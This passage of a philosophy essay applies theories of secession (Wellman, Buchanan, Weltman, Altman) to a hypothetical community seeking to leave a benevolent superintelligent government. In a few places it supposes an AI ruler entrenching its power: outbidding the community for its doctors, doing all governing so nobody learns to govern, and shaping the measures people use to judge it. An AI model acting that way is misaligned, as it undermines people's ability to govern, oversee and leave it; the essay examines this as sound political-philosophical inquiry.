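Antonio's story suggests how far such a claim could reach. He has to drive Bathsheba out of Pleasantville, but once she is in a safe town he may not keep her in the car, even if he is the country's best driver and she would be safer with him than on her own. In the same way, the superintelligent order could insist on ruling people who would otherwise be in danger, but its superior skill alone would not entitle it to rule people who would be safe without it. The comparison is imperfect because Bathsheba gets out of the car alone, while the community's majority would take children and unwilling voters with it.

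Even if the community fell short, the superintelligent order might not be entitled to refuse secession outright. Lindsay and Wellman (2003), in *Lincoln on Secession*, reject all ten of Abraham Lincoln's arguments against the secession of the American South. They think Lincoln could still have justified resisting the South because it meant to preserve slavery, but that he should first have offered to let the Southern states go if they abolished slavery for good, and used force only if they refused. They likewise think that if Lincoln feared the South would not pay its share of the national debt, he could have made the secession gradual or provisional until it had paid.

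By this reasoning, the superintelligent order would have to tell the community which abilities it lacked. If the community could run its courts and police but had no way to detect an epidemic early, the order would have to name this gap and let the community leave once it had closed the gap. The order might also hand over powers in stages, starting with those that the community could already exercise. Wellman doesn't say whether a group that could close the gap only with outside help counts as able to govern. *Secession and Political Capacity* takes up this question.

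Someone also has to judge whether the community is ready to govern itself. Lindsay and Wellman concede that neither separatists nor their opponents can judge impartially, and they are receptive to the philosopher Wayne Norman's proposal that international bodies settle such disputes under published rules. The problem would be worse for the community because the best forecaster of how it would manage alone is the superintelligence, which would lose territory if the community left. Human judges could be impartial, but they might have to rely on the superintelligence for their evidence.

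The claim-right that Lindsay and Wellman defend is also narrow, since it rules out only forcible resistance. They don't assume that others must recognise or help the new state. A superintelligence could fully respect this right and still defeat the secession, for example by offering the community's doctors and engineers such good terms that most stayed behind and the community could no longer govern itself.

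The two conditions give the community one advantage that Beran's theory doesn't clearly provide. In the earlier example, a port with 50,000 voters wanted to return to the superintelligent order after the community had left. On Wellman's theory, the community is now the remainder state, so the port may leave only if the rest of the community can function without it. Wellman allows a secession that would otherwise break this condition if the departing region keeps sharing the resources the remainder needs. The port could therefore leave if it guaranteed the community's access to its docks, and the superintelligent order could easily honour that guarantee.

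Lindsay and Wellman respond similarly to Lincoln's fear of endless secessions. Lincoln warned that South Carolina might soon leave the Confederacy just as it had left the Union. They reply that allowing harmless secessions doesn't commit anyone to allowing harmful ones, just as banning drunk driving doesn't require banning driving.

### How much ability is enough

Morris's most important objection is that Wellman says too little about the "requisite political functions" that both the new state and the remaining state must be able to perform. Morris argues that we can't tell which groups may secede until we know what these functions are and at what level a state must perform them. He expects Wellman to agree that more needs to be said.

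This gap often matters little in an ordinary secession. Norway in 1905 would have reached almost any required level that Sweden itself could reach. For the community, though, the outcome depends on the required level. Suppose it would have nine murders in a typical year under human police, compared with one under the superintelligent order. Nine murders would be a rate of 3 per 100,000 people, well within the range of states that everyone accepts as legitimate. The community would therefore keep order well enough if it had to match an acceptable state, but not if it had to match the government it wants to leave.

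The samaritan account gives a partial answer. If states may coerce people only to rescue them from danger, then a group is able enough to govern once its members are out of that danger, and a group with a murder rate like those of existing states would presumably qualify. But this answer exposes Wellman to Morris's second objection, that the duty to rescue could justify only the coercion necessary to prevent certain harms. It is hard to see how that duty would justify taxes for universities or public health care, and it would not establish that citizens must obey every valid law.

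Wellman can accept this and defend a very limited state. The community would then have an easy test to pass, but most existing states would be doing things they have no right to do. Or he can count more services among the necessary functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he might include the more important welfare rights. That would justify more of what modern states do, but the community would also have to be able to run hospitals, pensions and schools.

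In later work published in 2009, Wellman and the philosopher Andrew Altman define these functions more precisely, requiring that both the new state and what remains of the old one be able to protect human rights adequately. A community with slow government offices and disorganized records could meet this standard, provided its members were safe from violence and arbitrary arrest.

Which rights are on the list matters as much as the level of protection. If it contained only protections against killing, torture, enslavement and imprisonment without trial, many small states would show that 300,000 people can protect these rights without a superintelligence. If it also included health care, the community would have a harder task, especially if its hospitals had come to depend on advanced AI. Including a right to take part in government would strengthen the community's case, because the superintelligent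 order might itself violate that right, and the community would then have a remedial claim. The word "adequately" does not settle Morris's question about the level of protection, although it fits a fixed standard more naturally than a requirement to protect rights as well as the best available government could.

### Must the new state be as just as the old one?

Webb, citing page 79 of the 2005 book, reports that Wellman limits the right to secede to groups that "would not create a less just or democratic state". If that is Wellman's view, the standard does not seem to be fixed, and the community would have to match the superintelligent order in at least some respects.

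The page very probably belongs to the book's fourth chapter, *Lincoln on Secession*, since Morris cites page 53 when discussing the chapter before it and page 97 when discussing the chapter after. The chapter reviews the same ten arguments by Lincoln as Wellman's 2003 article with Peter Lindsay. One of them was that the Confederacy would not have a republican form of government. So the restriction Webb reports could in principle have been Lincoln's, and Wellman was only describing it.

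The 2003 article shows that Wellman accepted it himself. Lindsay and Wellman reject Lincoln's evidence that the Confederates had left "all men are created equal" out of a declaration of independence and "We, the People" out of their constitution. But they agree with the principle behind his argument, and say that no group has a right to secede in order to form a "substantially less just" state. A few pages later, in their own case against the South, they are stricter, allowing secession only to groups able and willing to form a state "at least as just" as the one they are leaving. A slightly less just state would pass the first test and fail the second. Neither version mentions democracy separately, so the democracy half of Webb's summary may come from Lincoln's concern with republican government or from new wording in the book.

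The article applies this matching standard to justice but not to prosperity. Lincoln also argued that Southerners would be poorer outside the Union, and Lindsay and Wellman answer that it was up to Southerners to decide whether independence was worth the cost. The two would probably earn more as investment brokers than as professors, they point out, and nobody thinks this obliges them to change jobs. Few people objected to the division of Czechoslovakia, although most observers expected Slovakia's economy to suffer.

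Lindsay and Wellman find one version of Lincoln's economic argument more compelling. On this version, nobody has a right to a maximally efficient state, but everyone has a right to a decent minimum, and a secession is wrong if it pushes people who voted against it into extreme hardship. They dismiss this only because they don't think the South would have become that poor. So for material welfare, they are at least open to a fixed standard that protects the unwilling minority.

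The community's prospects therefore depend on whether protecting rights less well makes a state less just or only less efficient. Suppose the community's human courts would wrongly convict ten people a year and the superintelligence's courts only one. If we count injustices, the new state is less just, and on the stricter formulation it has no right to exist. But the injustice that disqualified the South was slavery, which denied people their rights on purpose. The community's courts would give everyone the same rights and sometimes make mistakes. If justice depends on which rights institutions recognise and how fairly they treat people, the community could be as just as the superintelligent order, or more just if democracy also counts.

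The second reading also fits better with the rest of Wellman's theory. He thinks it would be wrong to colonise a country to improve its people's lives, so an independent country doesn't lose its right to govern itself because someone else would make fewer mistakes. It would be odd if a group seeking independence had to meet a test that existing countries may fail. One reply is that seceders, unlike existing countries that stay as they are, take unwilling people out of a better-protected position. That supports some protection for the 80,000 who voted to stay, but it doesn't show that the protection must equal what a superintelligence provides. Wellman doesn't supply the arguments needed to choose between the standards.

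### From the ability to govern to a claim on the land

Being able to govern a place doesn't by itself give anyone a claim to it. A competent foreign government could run Barbados, but that ability gives it no right to the island. If ability were enough, a superintelligence would have the strongest claim to every territory.

Wellman requires both the ability to govern and majority support for secession among the people in the territory. The objection is that neither explains why secessionists should get land that a state already governs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman replies that the only plausible explanation for a state's claim to its territory is that it uses the territory to perform its functions. If it can perform them just as well without the disputed part, and the people there can perform them for themselves, its claim to that part is open to challenge,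 and their wish to govern themselves can override it.

This reply works well against the superintelligent order, which needs the community's land even less than an ordinary state would. It does less to establish the community's own claim, because the fact that a state doesn't need a piece of land doesn't settle who should have it. Deciding by a vote of the residents would also favour people who had moved in last year in order to vote.

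Modern states claim authority over anyone in their territory, and Morris doesn't see how making people more secure could give a government so extensive a power. This is as much a problem for existing states as for seceders. He thinks that puzzlement about territorial rule may make people more sympathetic to a right to secede.

Another objection in the encyclopedia's entry is that Wellman relies on an unusually strong idea of self-determination. On the common understanding, a people has self-determination if it is free from outside interference and has a minimally democratic government in which everyone can take part as an equal. A right to these things would support a claim to territory only if the group could not have them without a territory of its own. This is a serious obstacle for Catalans or Quebeckers, who already live in democracies. But if the superintelligent order gives its subjects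 no real share in governing, even through a province of their own, the community could claim its territory on the common understanding too.

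## The case against a right to leave a just government

Wellman thinks a state may keep an unwilling region only if it could not protect people otherwise. Allen Buchanan's remedial theory gives a just state a stronger claim to its territory. The state has this claim because it provides justice to the people living there, and keeps it as long as it does so. Secession, like revolution, is then a last resort against serious and persistent wrongs.

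### The wrongs that justify leaving

Buchanan lists three injustices: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of an agreement on autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Baltic republics, which could rightfully leave the Soviet Union in 1991, as an example of annexation, and Kosovo, whose autonomy Slobodan Milošević destroyed in 1989, as an example of broken autonomy. More recently Buchanan has considered a fourth injustice, a state's refusal to negotiate about autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. Stricter remedial theorists would accept only the first of the four.

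The theory explains how a state can lose land it rightfully held, which is hard to explain with choice theories. Annexed peoples take back land that belonged to them. In the other cases, the state has stopped doing what gave it a claim to the land.

Margaret Moore and other critics object that most separatists want a state for their nation, whether or not anyone has wronged them. Remedial theorists reply that they are describing only the right to leave unilaterally, and that a nation without that right can still have a strong claim to govern itself within the state. Buchanan's *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995) argues that autonomy challenges a state more deeply than secession does, because secession replaces one sovereign with two and leaves the idea of sovereignty unchanged, while a self-governing province forces the state to share its power. This argument fits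 the community poorly, because its members object to the kind of ruler they have, and a polity of human officials would differ in kind from the superintelligent order.

Buchanan's theory gives the community no right to leave unilaterally, because the example rules out every wrong on his list. The community could ask to become a self-governing province, and if the superintelligent order refused even to discuss it, the possible fourth ground might apply. In *Secession as a Remedial Right*, Seymour (2007) goes further and counts a state's failure to respect internal self-government as an injustice that can justify leaving. But he gives this protection to nations, and the community need not be one.

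The case against a right to leave is less secure than it looks, because Buchanan requires more of a just state than good results. According to Lee's *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, Buchanan holds that a state is entitled to its whole territory if it adequately protects human rights, democracy and justice. A superintelligence that nobody can vote out arguably fails to protect democracy. Buchanan could answer that a lack of democracy is not among the wrongs that justify secession, but he would then have to explain why nobody may leave a government that lacks a full claim to its territory.

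Even if the community has no right to leave, the superintelligent order may not be entitled to stop it by force. According to the encyclopedia's entry, philosophers have hardly discussed when a state may use force against secessionists who are in the wrong. On the usual view of just war, only grave wrongs justify violence, and 300,000 people setting up their own courts is not obviously a grave wrong.

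### What each rule would lead governments to do

Buchanan also judges rules by the behaviour they would encourage. If international law let any province leave after a large majority voted for it, central governments would hesitate to create provinces, since each would be a step towards losing territory. They might also stop members of a minority from moving to a province where they could become the majority. Separatists would have reason to gather in one province and drive out everyone else before the vote. Buchanan points to Kansas before the American Civil War, where the prospect of a vote on slavery led each side to try to expel the other.

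A remedial rule would have better effects. A government that treated its people justly could hand power to its provinces without fear of losing them, and an unjust government would have a reason to reform.

Lee replies that when a government wrongly suppresses a minority for fear of secession, the government is to blame, not the theory. Campaigns for gay rights may provoke conservatives into passing hostile laws, but this doesn't show that gay people lack those rights. Lee agrees that lawmakers should take such reactions into account, and thinks they should design the law to discourage bad motives. Wellman (2010) also argues, in *The morality of secession*, that Buchanan overestimates the case against letting international law recognise a right to leave even when there has been no prior injustice.

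Buchanan's deeper reason for giving incentives so much weight is that he thinks the right to secede is a right to create a legitimate state. Legitimate statehood, in his view, is a status in international law, so nobody can settle who has the right without asking how recognising it would affect existing institutions. In a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns against using intuitions about isolated imaginary cases to settle whether states must stand aside. The worked example is such a case, but his warning applies most clearly to the drafting of law. A government may wrong particular people by refusing to let them go even if a rule allowing secession would be too dangerous to give to every government and separatist movement.

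Incentives matter less for the superintelligent order, because the example assumes that it respects people's rights even when doing so is to its disadvantage. But a less scrupulous AI government could easily get around a choice theory. The theory lets a group leave only if it can govern itself, and people learn to govern by running councils, courts and clinics. A government that wanted to keep the community could do all this work so well that nobody there learned how. It would commit none of the wrongs on Buchanan's list, yet the community would never meet the capacity condition. Buchanan's worry about provinces is therefore more serious here, because the self-government that a ruler afraid of secession would withhold is also how the community learns to govern.

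### Rich regions and very small states

Buchanan also objects that choice theories let the rich abandon the poor. He believes people have obligations to fellow citizens who can do nothing for them in return, and that redistributing wealth is one of a state's main purposes. On this view, a region should not be allowed to secede just because it would be richer alone. Buchanan thinks this motive explains some of the support for the secessions of Biafra from Nigeria, Katanga from Congo and Slovenia from Yugoslavia.

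Secessionists usually complain that the state is exploiting them. Biafrans noted that their region held 22 per cent of Nigeria's population but supplied over 38 per cent of its revenue. Buchanan observes that such figures show exploitation only if we already know how much a rich region owes a poor one, and secessionists seldom say how much that is.

Wellman answers that whether a rich region may leave is a separate question from what it owes, just as a wealthy spouse may divorce and still have to pay support. The distinction is sound, but his answer has the same gap as Gauthier's comparison with divorce, because no court could make a departed region pay.

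Here the community that leaves is the poorer party, so the objection has little force unless the community controls some scarce resource. Buchanan's view of obligation might even help the community. If people owe one another support only because they cooperate for mutual advantage, the superintelligent order would owe the community nothing once the community left. If people owe one another support simply as human beings, some of the order's duties might survive the separation.

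Wellman, like Beran, faces the objection that a right to secede would lead to ever smaller states. He relies on the capacity condition, arguing that groups with fewer people and resources are less likely to build a working state. The more a choice theorist relies on the difficulty of governing to prevent fragmentation, the higher the standard the community has to meet. But fragmentation would be less dangerous in a world with a superintelligent order, which could keep peace among many small polities and trade with all of them. A choice theorist could therefore set a lower standard there than in a world of ordinary states.

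### When danger removes the right

The argument from risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more damaging to choice theories, because it accepts that self-determination matters a great deal. Norway's departure from Sweden in 1905 was peaceful and did Sweden relatively little harm, so it would have been unreasonable for the Swedish government to insist that the Norwegians first prove they had suffered serious injustice.

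Croatia left Yugoslavia under very different conditions. Its leaders declared independence without committing to protect the Serbs who lived there, many of whom remembered Croats massacring Serbs during the Second World War. Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia could easily mobilise this minority, and a genocidal conflict followed. Buchanan also blames the foreign governments that recognised Croatia without insisting on guarantees for minorities, and Freeman notes that Croatia had not met the European Union's criteria.

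The entry concludes that the greater the danger, the graver the injustice a group must have suffered before it has a right to secede. When the danger is high and the injustice is slight, the group can claim at most autonomy within the state.

The entry argues that Wellman's theory would be inconsistent if he answered that the danger merely outweighs the group's right. He holds that a group has no right at all if the new polity could not protect its members, so he already accepts that one kind of danger removes the right. He has no good reason to say that an equally serious danger of another kind merely outweighs it.

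This is a strong objection to the theory in general, but it does not show that the community must have suffered an injustice to have a right to leave. The superintelligent order could presumably prevent a war, so the main danger is that the new polity would fail its own members, a danger that Wellman already counts as removing the right. The argument does change how to assess the capacity condition, because a prediction that the community will probably govern itself well enough is not sufficient if the unlikely outcomes are terrible.

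One version of the community is almost certain to have nine murders a year instead of the one it would have under the superintelligent order. Another has a 90 per cent chance of matching the order's record and a 10 per cent chance that its water supply and hospitals fail in the first winter and 3,000 people die. On average, the first loses eight more lives a year than it would under the order, and the second loses 300 in that winter. The second secession is more dangerous, although its most likely outcome is better. A community that would predictably govern itself somewhat worse is closer to Norway's case than to Croatia's.

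It is hard to judge where the real community would fall, because people who have lived under a superintelligence would have no record of running a modern society without one. Buchanan's later work holds that a group's moral right to secede depends partly on whether existing institutions can contain the risks. The superintelligent order is the institution best placed to contain them, for instance by standing ready to restart a failed water system. Its willingness to help would make secession less risky and so strengthen the community's claim to leave. If it announced that it would never help, it would raise the risk, and could then cite that risk as a reason to refuse secession.

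### Weltman's test of everyone's justice

In *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, Daniel Weltman holds that a group may secede only if doing so would make the world more just. He rejects both injustice and majority choice as the test for secession. His theory starts from cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings matter equally and that the group they belong to makes no difference to what justice requires for them. His test works with any cosmopolitan account of justice.

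The theory is sometimes more permissive than Buchanan's. If an independent California would make the world more just by opening its borders, it could leave even though the United States had not gravely wronged it. But if Californian taxes did a great deal for poorer Americans, California would have to stay even if every Californian wanted to leave. Weltman concedes that this is hardly a right, since it disappears whenever using it would make the world less just.

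Weltman thinks that cosmopolitans cannot consistently let self-determination override justice. He imagines a group that wants to leave a state so that it can spend its money on a splendid opera house, while the state wants to tax the group to save five million foreigners from starving. Letting the group go puts self-determination above justice, as Wellman's theory does. If a theorist refuses, she puts justice first, and Weltman sees no reason why she should not do the same in every other conflict. Philosophers such as Anna Stilz and Cécile Fabre seek a middle position, on which a group may govern itself once it has met its basic duties to outsiders. Weltman argues that these views also end up putting either self-determination or justice first.

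Weltman adds that choice theorists already put justice ahead of self-government in some cases. First Nations in Quebec have opposed its independence because they fear they would fare worse in a separate Quebec. If a choice theorist forbids a secession that would seriously mistreat such a minority, she is putting justice ahead of a majority's wish to govern itself, as Weltman does in every case.

The opera house argument is weaker than it seems, because many rights give way to a catastrophe without giving way to every small improvement. A doctor may break a patient's confidence to stop a murder, but not to make the patient's family slightly better off. Similarly, someone who would stop the opera house to prevent five million deaths need not stop every secession that makes the world a little less just. Weltman regards such compromises as ad hoc exceptions, but whether they are depends on whether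 the choice theorist can explain where the limit lies.

On Weltman's theory, the community probably has no right to leave, because its members would be less well protected and outsiders would not obviously gain. The answer could be different on another account of justice, such as the philosopher Onora O'Neill's, which Weltman also uses to illustrate his theory. On her view, just institutions are those that best secure everyone's freedom. If people are unfree under a ruler they cannot control, secession might secure more freedom even though it brought more crime. Effects on outsiders could also change the answer. Weltman imagines a case in which California should leave because the United States would then be too poor to overthrow a foreign government. Similarly, a community that preserved the skill of governing without advanced AI might be valuable to everyone if the superintelligence ever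 failed.

The theory's most serious problem is that it implies colonial rule is not wrong in itself. Weltman accepts this, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Laura Valentini. She argues that if colonialism is wrong because it goes against individuals' wills, then every government needs every citizen's consent. If it is wrong because it goes against a group's will, then groups matter in their own right, and we would have to respect a tyrannical state's will against its own people's wishes. Weltman finds the theory's implication tolerable because every actual colonial empire was plainly unjust, so a just colony exists only in principle.

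That reassurance fails for a superintelligence, which by assumption really would govern better than the people it took over. In *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, Weltman (2018) says the right to secede includes a claim against being annexed, but he favours the same test of overall justice for joining states as for splitting them. A community that left the superintelligent order would therefore have no secure protection against being taken back. Neither would Iceland, a peaceful democracy that has never belonged to the order, if a superintelligence could protect Icelanders better than their own government does.

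### The choice theorist's best reply

Choice theorists can point out that few people think a superintelligence could rightfully annex Iceland to lower its already low murder rate. Wellman's judgement about colonies therefore seems to hold even when the ruler really would govern better. If the community's members could govern themselves as well as Icelanders do, it is hard to see why merely starting out under the superintelligence should weaken their claim to independence.

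Buchanan can avoid the conclusion about annexation with an answer that Weltman lacks. Iceland's government is just, so it has a claim to its territory that outsiders must respect, and the superintelligent order has the same claim to the community's land. But then the community's freedom depends on who happened to be governing when the question arose. Buchanan can argue that this is worth accepting for the sake of stable borders in a world of dangerous governments. That defence is weaker when the government left behind is secure and can keep the peace on both sides of the new border.

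Wellman makes the same point about authority in a recent comparison with parents, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parents may rule a small child because the child needs them to. They have less authority over a sixteen-year-old and none over a grown child, however wise they are. Weltman compares his own theory to Anca Gheaus's proposal that authority over a child should go to the best available parent. The two views differ most clearly over grown children. On Wellman's view, a mother has no right to run her thirty-year-old son's life, even if she is still the best adviser available to him.

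The comparison also raises a problem for the reply, because a grown man who manages badly harms mainly himself, whereas bad government in the community would also harm people who voted against leaving. In the version with nine murders a year, if the eight extra deaths were spread evenly across the population, about three of those victims each year would be among the 80,000 who wanted to stay or their families. The choice theorist has to tell those who wanted to stay that a government able to prevent these deaths was right to withdraw.

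She also has to stop arguing that leaving is better for everyone concerned, and rest her case on the majority's claim to govern itself. That claim can outweigh a moderate loss of safety but not a disaster, as her answer to the opera house requires. She therefore has to say how badly a new polity may govern before its members' safety matters more than their independence.

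## How well a departing community must be able to govern

Choice theorists agree that a new polity must be able to govern, but they rarely say how well. This capacity condition has at least three readings. On a fixed standard, the new polity must protect its members' rights up to a set threshold, even if other governments do better. On a matching standard, it must protect those rights about as well as the state it leaves. On a rising standard, it must reach a threshold that goes up as better protection becomes attainable.

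An example with made-up figures shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose that 0.5 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five under the superintelligent order, and that 4 would in the new polity. The United Nations' development target for every country is a rate of 25 or lower by 2030. A rate of 4 is roughly that of Britain or France today, and no country has come close to 0.5. In a community with 3,000 births a year, leaving would raise the number of deaths among children under five from one or two a year to about 12.

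| Reading of the capacity condition | Rate the new polity must reach | Result at 4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the UN target as the threshold | 25 | Passes |
| Matching | About 0.5 | Fails |
| Rising, judged by what the new polity itself could achieve | Perhaps 4 | Probably passes |
| Rising, judged by what any government could achieve | About 0.5 | Fails |

The rising standard gives no verdict until someone says who must be able to attain the better result.

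### A set threshold

Altman and Wellman (2009) are the clearest defenders of the fixed standard. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, they require only that a state adequately protect its members' human rights and respect everyone else's. They define human rights as the protections people generally need to live a minimally decent life, and they include health care among them.

Altman and Wellman defend the word "adequately" with a story about two parents, Jane and Jack, whose neighbours know much more about education and would make better decisions about the children's schooling. They think the neighbours still may not overrule the parents unless the parents are negligent. The neighbours shouldn't even weigh the benefits of stepping in, because interfering would wrong Jane and Jack, which is reason enough not to do it. On this view, the ten lives count against the community's decision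 to leave, but they don't entitle anyone to stop it.

The story covers only part of the community's case, because the neighbours never had authority over the children, while the superintelligent order already governs the community. A defender of the fixed standard must therefore also show that refusing a secession is like taking over an independent country. In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Kim Angell and Robert Huseby make this comparison. They think that our reasons against annexing an independent Catalonia are much like our reasons for letting Catalonia leave. *Secession and Annexation*, which discusses Crimea, also argues from the wrong of annexation to the possible legitimacy of secession, based on people's claims to the places they occupy.

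*A Nationalist Theory of Secession* (Maguire 2022) reconstructs Altman and Wellman's account of why it is wrong to rule a capable group against its will. On their account, doing so treats the group's members as if they couldn't govern themselves, much as a law against women driving would insult the women who drive safely. The comparison suits a fixed standard of governing ability, because people can pass a driving test by driving safely, even if they don't drive as well as the examiner.

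Maguire discusses two objections. Eric Cavallero points out that a hospital's staff may be able to remove his tonsils without having any right to do it. Maguire answers that an interest in using one's abilities can give way to other people's rights, such as a patient's right over his own body. That answer is a problem for the community, since the 80,000 who voted to stay look like patients who have refused the operation. Steven Weimer objects that the citizens of a democracy already use their capacity for self-government, so a state that refuses secession doesn't insult them. This objection is much weaker when applied to a superintelligent order that gives its subjects no real part in governing.

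The same account weakens the order's own claim. Altman and Wellman think outsiders owe respect to a legitimate state because its citizens have achieved something together by keeping it going. If a superintelligence does nearly all of that work, its subjects have achieved little together.

Buchanan also sets a fixed threshold, but he uses it to judge whether a state may rule. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, quotes his test, which a state passes if it does "a credible job" of protecting the most basic human rights by means that respect those rights. His list includes life, physical security, subsistence and fair legal process, but no separate right to health care, so a difference between 0.5 and 4 would hardly affect the result. The new polity would meet this threshold, but the superintelligent order does too, so on Buchanan's theory the test doesn't help the community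 to leave.

The usefulness of a fixed standard depends on its threshold. Angell and Huseby object that Altman and Wellman never say what quality of schooling or medicine is sufficient, which makes it hard to tell whether a small place such as Aran, a Pyrenean valley of about 10,000 people inside Catalonia, could qualify. The UN target looks too lenient for the community, which would meet it at a rate of 24 while losing 72 young children a year, about 70 more than under the superintelligent order.

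Raising the threshold would also leave fewer existing states with a claim to be left alone, because Altman and Wellman apply the same threshold to them. They already think that most states fall short and have no right against armed intervention. If the threshold for child deaths were 4, most countries would fail it. So a defender can set a much stricter threshold than the UN target, but anyone who makes it too strict for the new polity to meet must also deny that Britain and France are entitled to independence.

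### Parity with the government left behind

Lindsay and Wellman require a new state to be "at least as just" as the old one, which is a matching standard limited to justice. Weltman's test of overall justice compares the effects on everyone in the world, but it would often be as strict for the community.

A good argument for matching starts from Wellman's view that a state may coerce people without their consent only to keep them and their neighbours out of danger. The new polity would use force against the 80,000 who voted to stay, who already had a better protector and so weren't in danger. A parent among them could ask why she must obey a government that makes her child eight times as likely to die before age five. On Wellman's premises, the new polity's force seems unnecessary.

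Wellman can reply that the danger requires one government over a continuous territory, but that the duty to rescue doesn't determine which one. If two candidates could each do the job, the residents may choose between them by majority vote. Some reply like this seems necessary. France has roughly 650,000 births a year and loses about 2 more young children per 1,000 than Japan does, or more than a thousand additional deaths a year. If a government could use force only where no one else would do better, French parents who admired the Japanese health ministry would have grounds to object to the French state's existence.

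The matching standard also has strange results, because it depends on the government a group is leaving. Suppose two provinces would each have a child mortality rate of 4 after seceding. The one leaving a state with a rate of 8 would pass, while the one leaving the superintelligent order would fail, though children would be equally safe in both. A third province, with a rate of 50, could leave a state with a rate of 60 and pass, although it would be losing twice as many children as the UN target permits. A community leaving the superintelligent order would also find the standard harder to meet whenever the superintelligence improved, even if the community's own hospitals stayed the same.

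Only the parent's complaint is left of the argument. Her child would lose an existing protection, and losing it seems worse than never having had it. Such losses are a serious matter in human rights law.

### What is attainable, and by whom

A threshold for decent government can hardly stay the same over time. In 1900, well over one child in ten died before age five even in the richest countries, and we don't conclude that all their governments were illegitimate. A rich country with that rate today would be failing its people shamefully, because it could buy vaccines and clean water that would prevent most of the deaths.

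Altman and Wellman's definition of human rights allows for the requirements on governments to rise. They tie human rights to the standard threats that people face "in modern society", and they call their list a first approximation. If preventing nearly all child deaths became routine, a childhood cancer that we now regard as bad luck might come to count as a threat that every government must protect people from. They don't draw that conclusion, and none of the main choice theories explicitly sets a rising standard.

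The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966, recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health and tells states to work towards reducing infant mortality. Since many states can't secure such rights at once, the covenant asks each of them to move towards full realisation step by step, using the maximum of its available resources. The committee that monitors the covenant added a presumption against going backwards. In 1990 it said that states must fully justify any deliberate step backwards, and in 2000 it said that a state taking such a step in health must prove that it first considered all the alternatives with the greatest care.

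The committee judges what is "attainable" by a person's biological condition and the resources of the state concerned, so a poor country with a rate of 30 doesn't breach the covenant merely because Norway's rate is about 2. The new polity would apparently comply with a rate of 4 if that were the best it could do with its own doctors.

The community's ban on advanced AI complicates this, because the community could have done better and chose not to. The committee counts resources that a state can get through international cooperation as available. A government that refused a cheap and effective vaccine could hardly claim to have done all it could, and the superintelligent order might describe the ban in the same way. The community would say that the ban is more like a country's refusal of nuclear power, which may leave its air dirtier but which nobody regards as a breach of the right to health.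 The two refusals differ partly in how many people die as a result and partly in whether the people refusing have a serious reason. Not wanting an AI that could govern them is a serious reason, but it doesn't justify refusing every useful machine. The ban, as the example defines it, covers only systems that could take over the officials' work, so the community could keep a program that reads X-rays. If it banned that too, the resulting deaths would be harder to defend.

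### Whether a people may choose the loss

The community might argue that the presumption against going backwards protects people from their governments, and so doesn't apply when the people themselves decide. But the law probably wouldn't let the new polity start afresh. In 1997 the committee for the companion covenant, on civil and political rights, said that once people have that covenant's protection, it goes with the territory even if the state breaks up. People therefore keep their rights when a border moves, but this doesn't guarantee them the same services, such as hospital care.

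The covenants also give the community a possible defense. As Stilz notes, both begin by declaring that all peoples have a right of self-determination, by which "they freely determine their political status". The committee judges a backward step in the light of all the rights in the covenant, including this one, so a lawyer for the community could argue that self-determination justifies the loss. The weak point in this argument is that international law has seldom treated a region of an existing state as a "people" entitled to independence.

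The simplest moral argument is that the community waives its claim to what it gives up. Competent adults may refuse medical treatment, and Angell and Huseby infer that a hermit who is already educated and willing to go without health care could meet Altman and Wellman's condition alone. So could a polity of any size made up entirely of such people. But those who die in the example are children, and the 120,000, like Gauthier's divorcing couple, can accept a loss only for themselves.

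The majority also can't defend the vote by saying that a self-governing people has a right to make its own mistakes. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, accepts that sometimes nobody has the right to stop an individual from acting badly, but denies that this covers acts that violate other people's rights. So whether he would object to the vote depends on what the children have a right to. If each child has a right to the protection that the superintelligence provides, the majority may not vote it away. If each child has a right only to adequate care, which a community with a rate of 4 per 1,000 surely provides by today's standards, the vote deprives the children of a great benefit but violates no right. The majority can't settle by vote which of these is correct, because what the right requires determines what is open to a vote.

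Another reason not to build the presumption into the capacity condition is that existing states don't have to meet it to stay independent. If a state cuts its health budget and more children die, it may breach the covenant and the committee may criticise it, but a better-run neighbour doesn't gain the right to govern it. Altman and Wellman likewise say that others should respect a legitimate state's decisions even when those decisions deserve serious moral criticism. The duty to keep improving applies to people who already have the right to govern. It seems fair to hold the new polity to that duty from its first day, and to ask its leaders why they couldn't have prevented more of the ten deaths, but not to make the duty a condition of independence.

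### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The matching standard rests on the idea that whoever governs best should govern, and so does the rising standard when it is based on what any government could achieve. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost illustrates it with a case from Wisconsin, where in 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they were warned about its limitations and the program didn't decide the sentence. Even if COMPAS had predicted better than the judges, which is doubtful, that alone wouldn't have given it the right to send someone to prison.

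Some familiar arguments against rule by experts are weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. Robert Dahl, as Rost recounts, argued that no group of people has ever had the knowledge and virtue that expert rulers would need. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and the example assumes that it governs well. Estlund's objection still applies, because it allows that the expert may be right. Stilz offers a reason why being right isn't enough. People are "takers" of their institutions, who care about what they receive, but they are also "makers", who have an interest in deciding together how to order their common life. A superintelligence could give its subjects everything they need as takers and still leave them no part in those decisions.

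Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the superintelligent order a better argument. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Parents already have reason to keep their children alive, and ten more children a year would live if the superintelligence ran the hospitals. Rost objects that Raz's test requires people to be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, and that a superintelligence could shape the measures they use. This worry is serious for matters like wrongful convictions, which are hard to detect without a better judge than the court, but less so for child deaths, which anyone can count. But if the superintelligence passes Raz's test for medicine, that shows only that parents and doctors should follow its medical instructions, and doesn't settle who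 should write the criminal law. Parents and doctors in an independent polity could follow those instructions too, as doctors everywhere follow guidelines that foreigners wrote.

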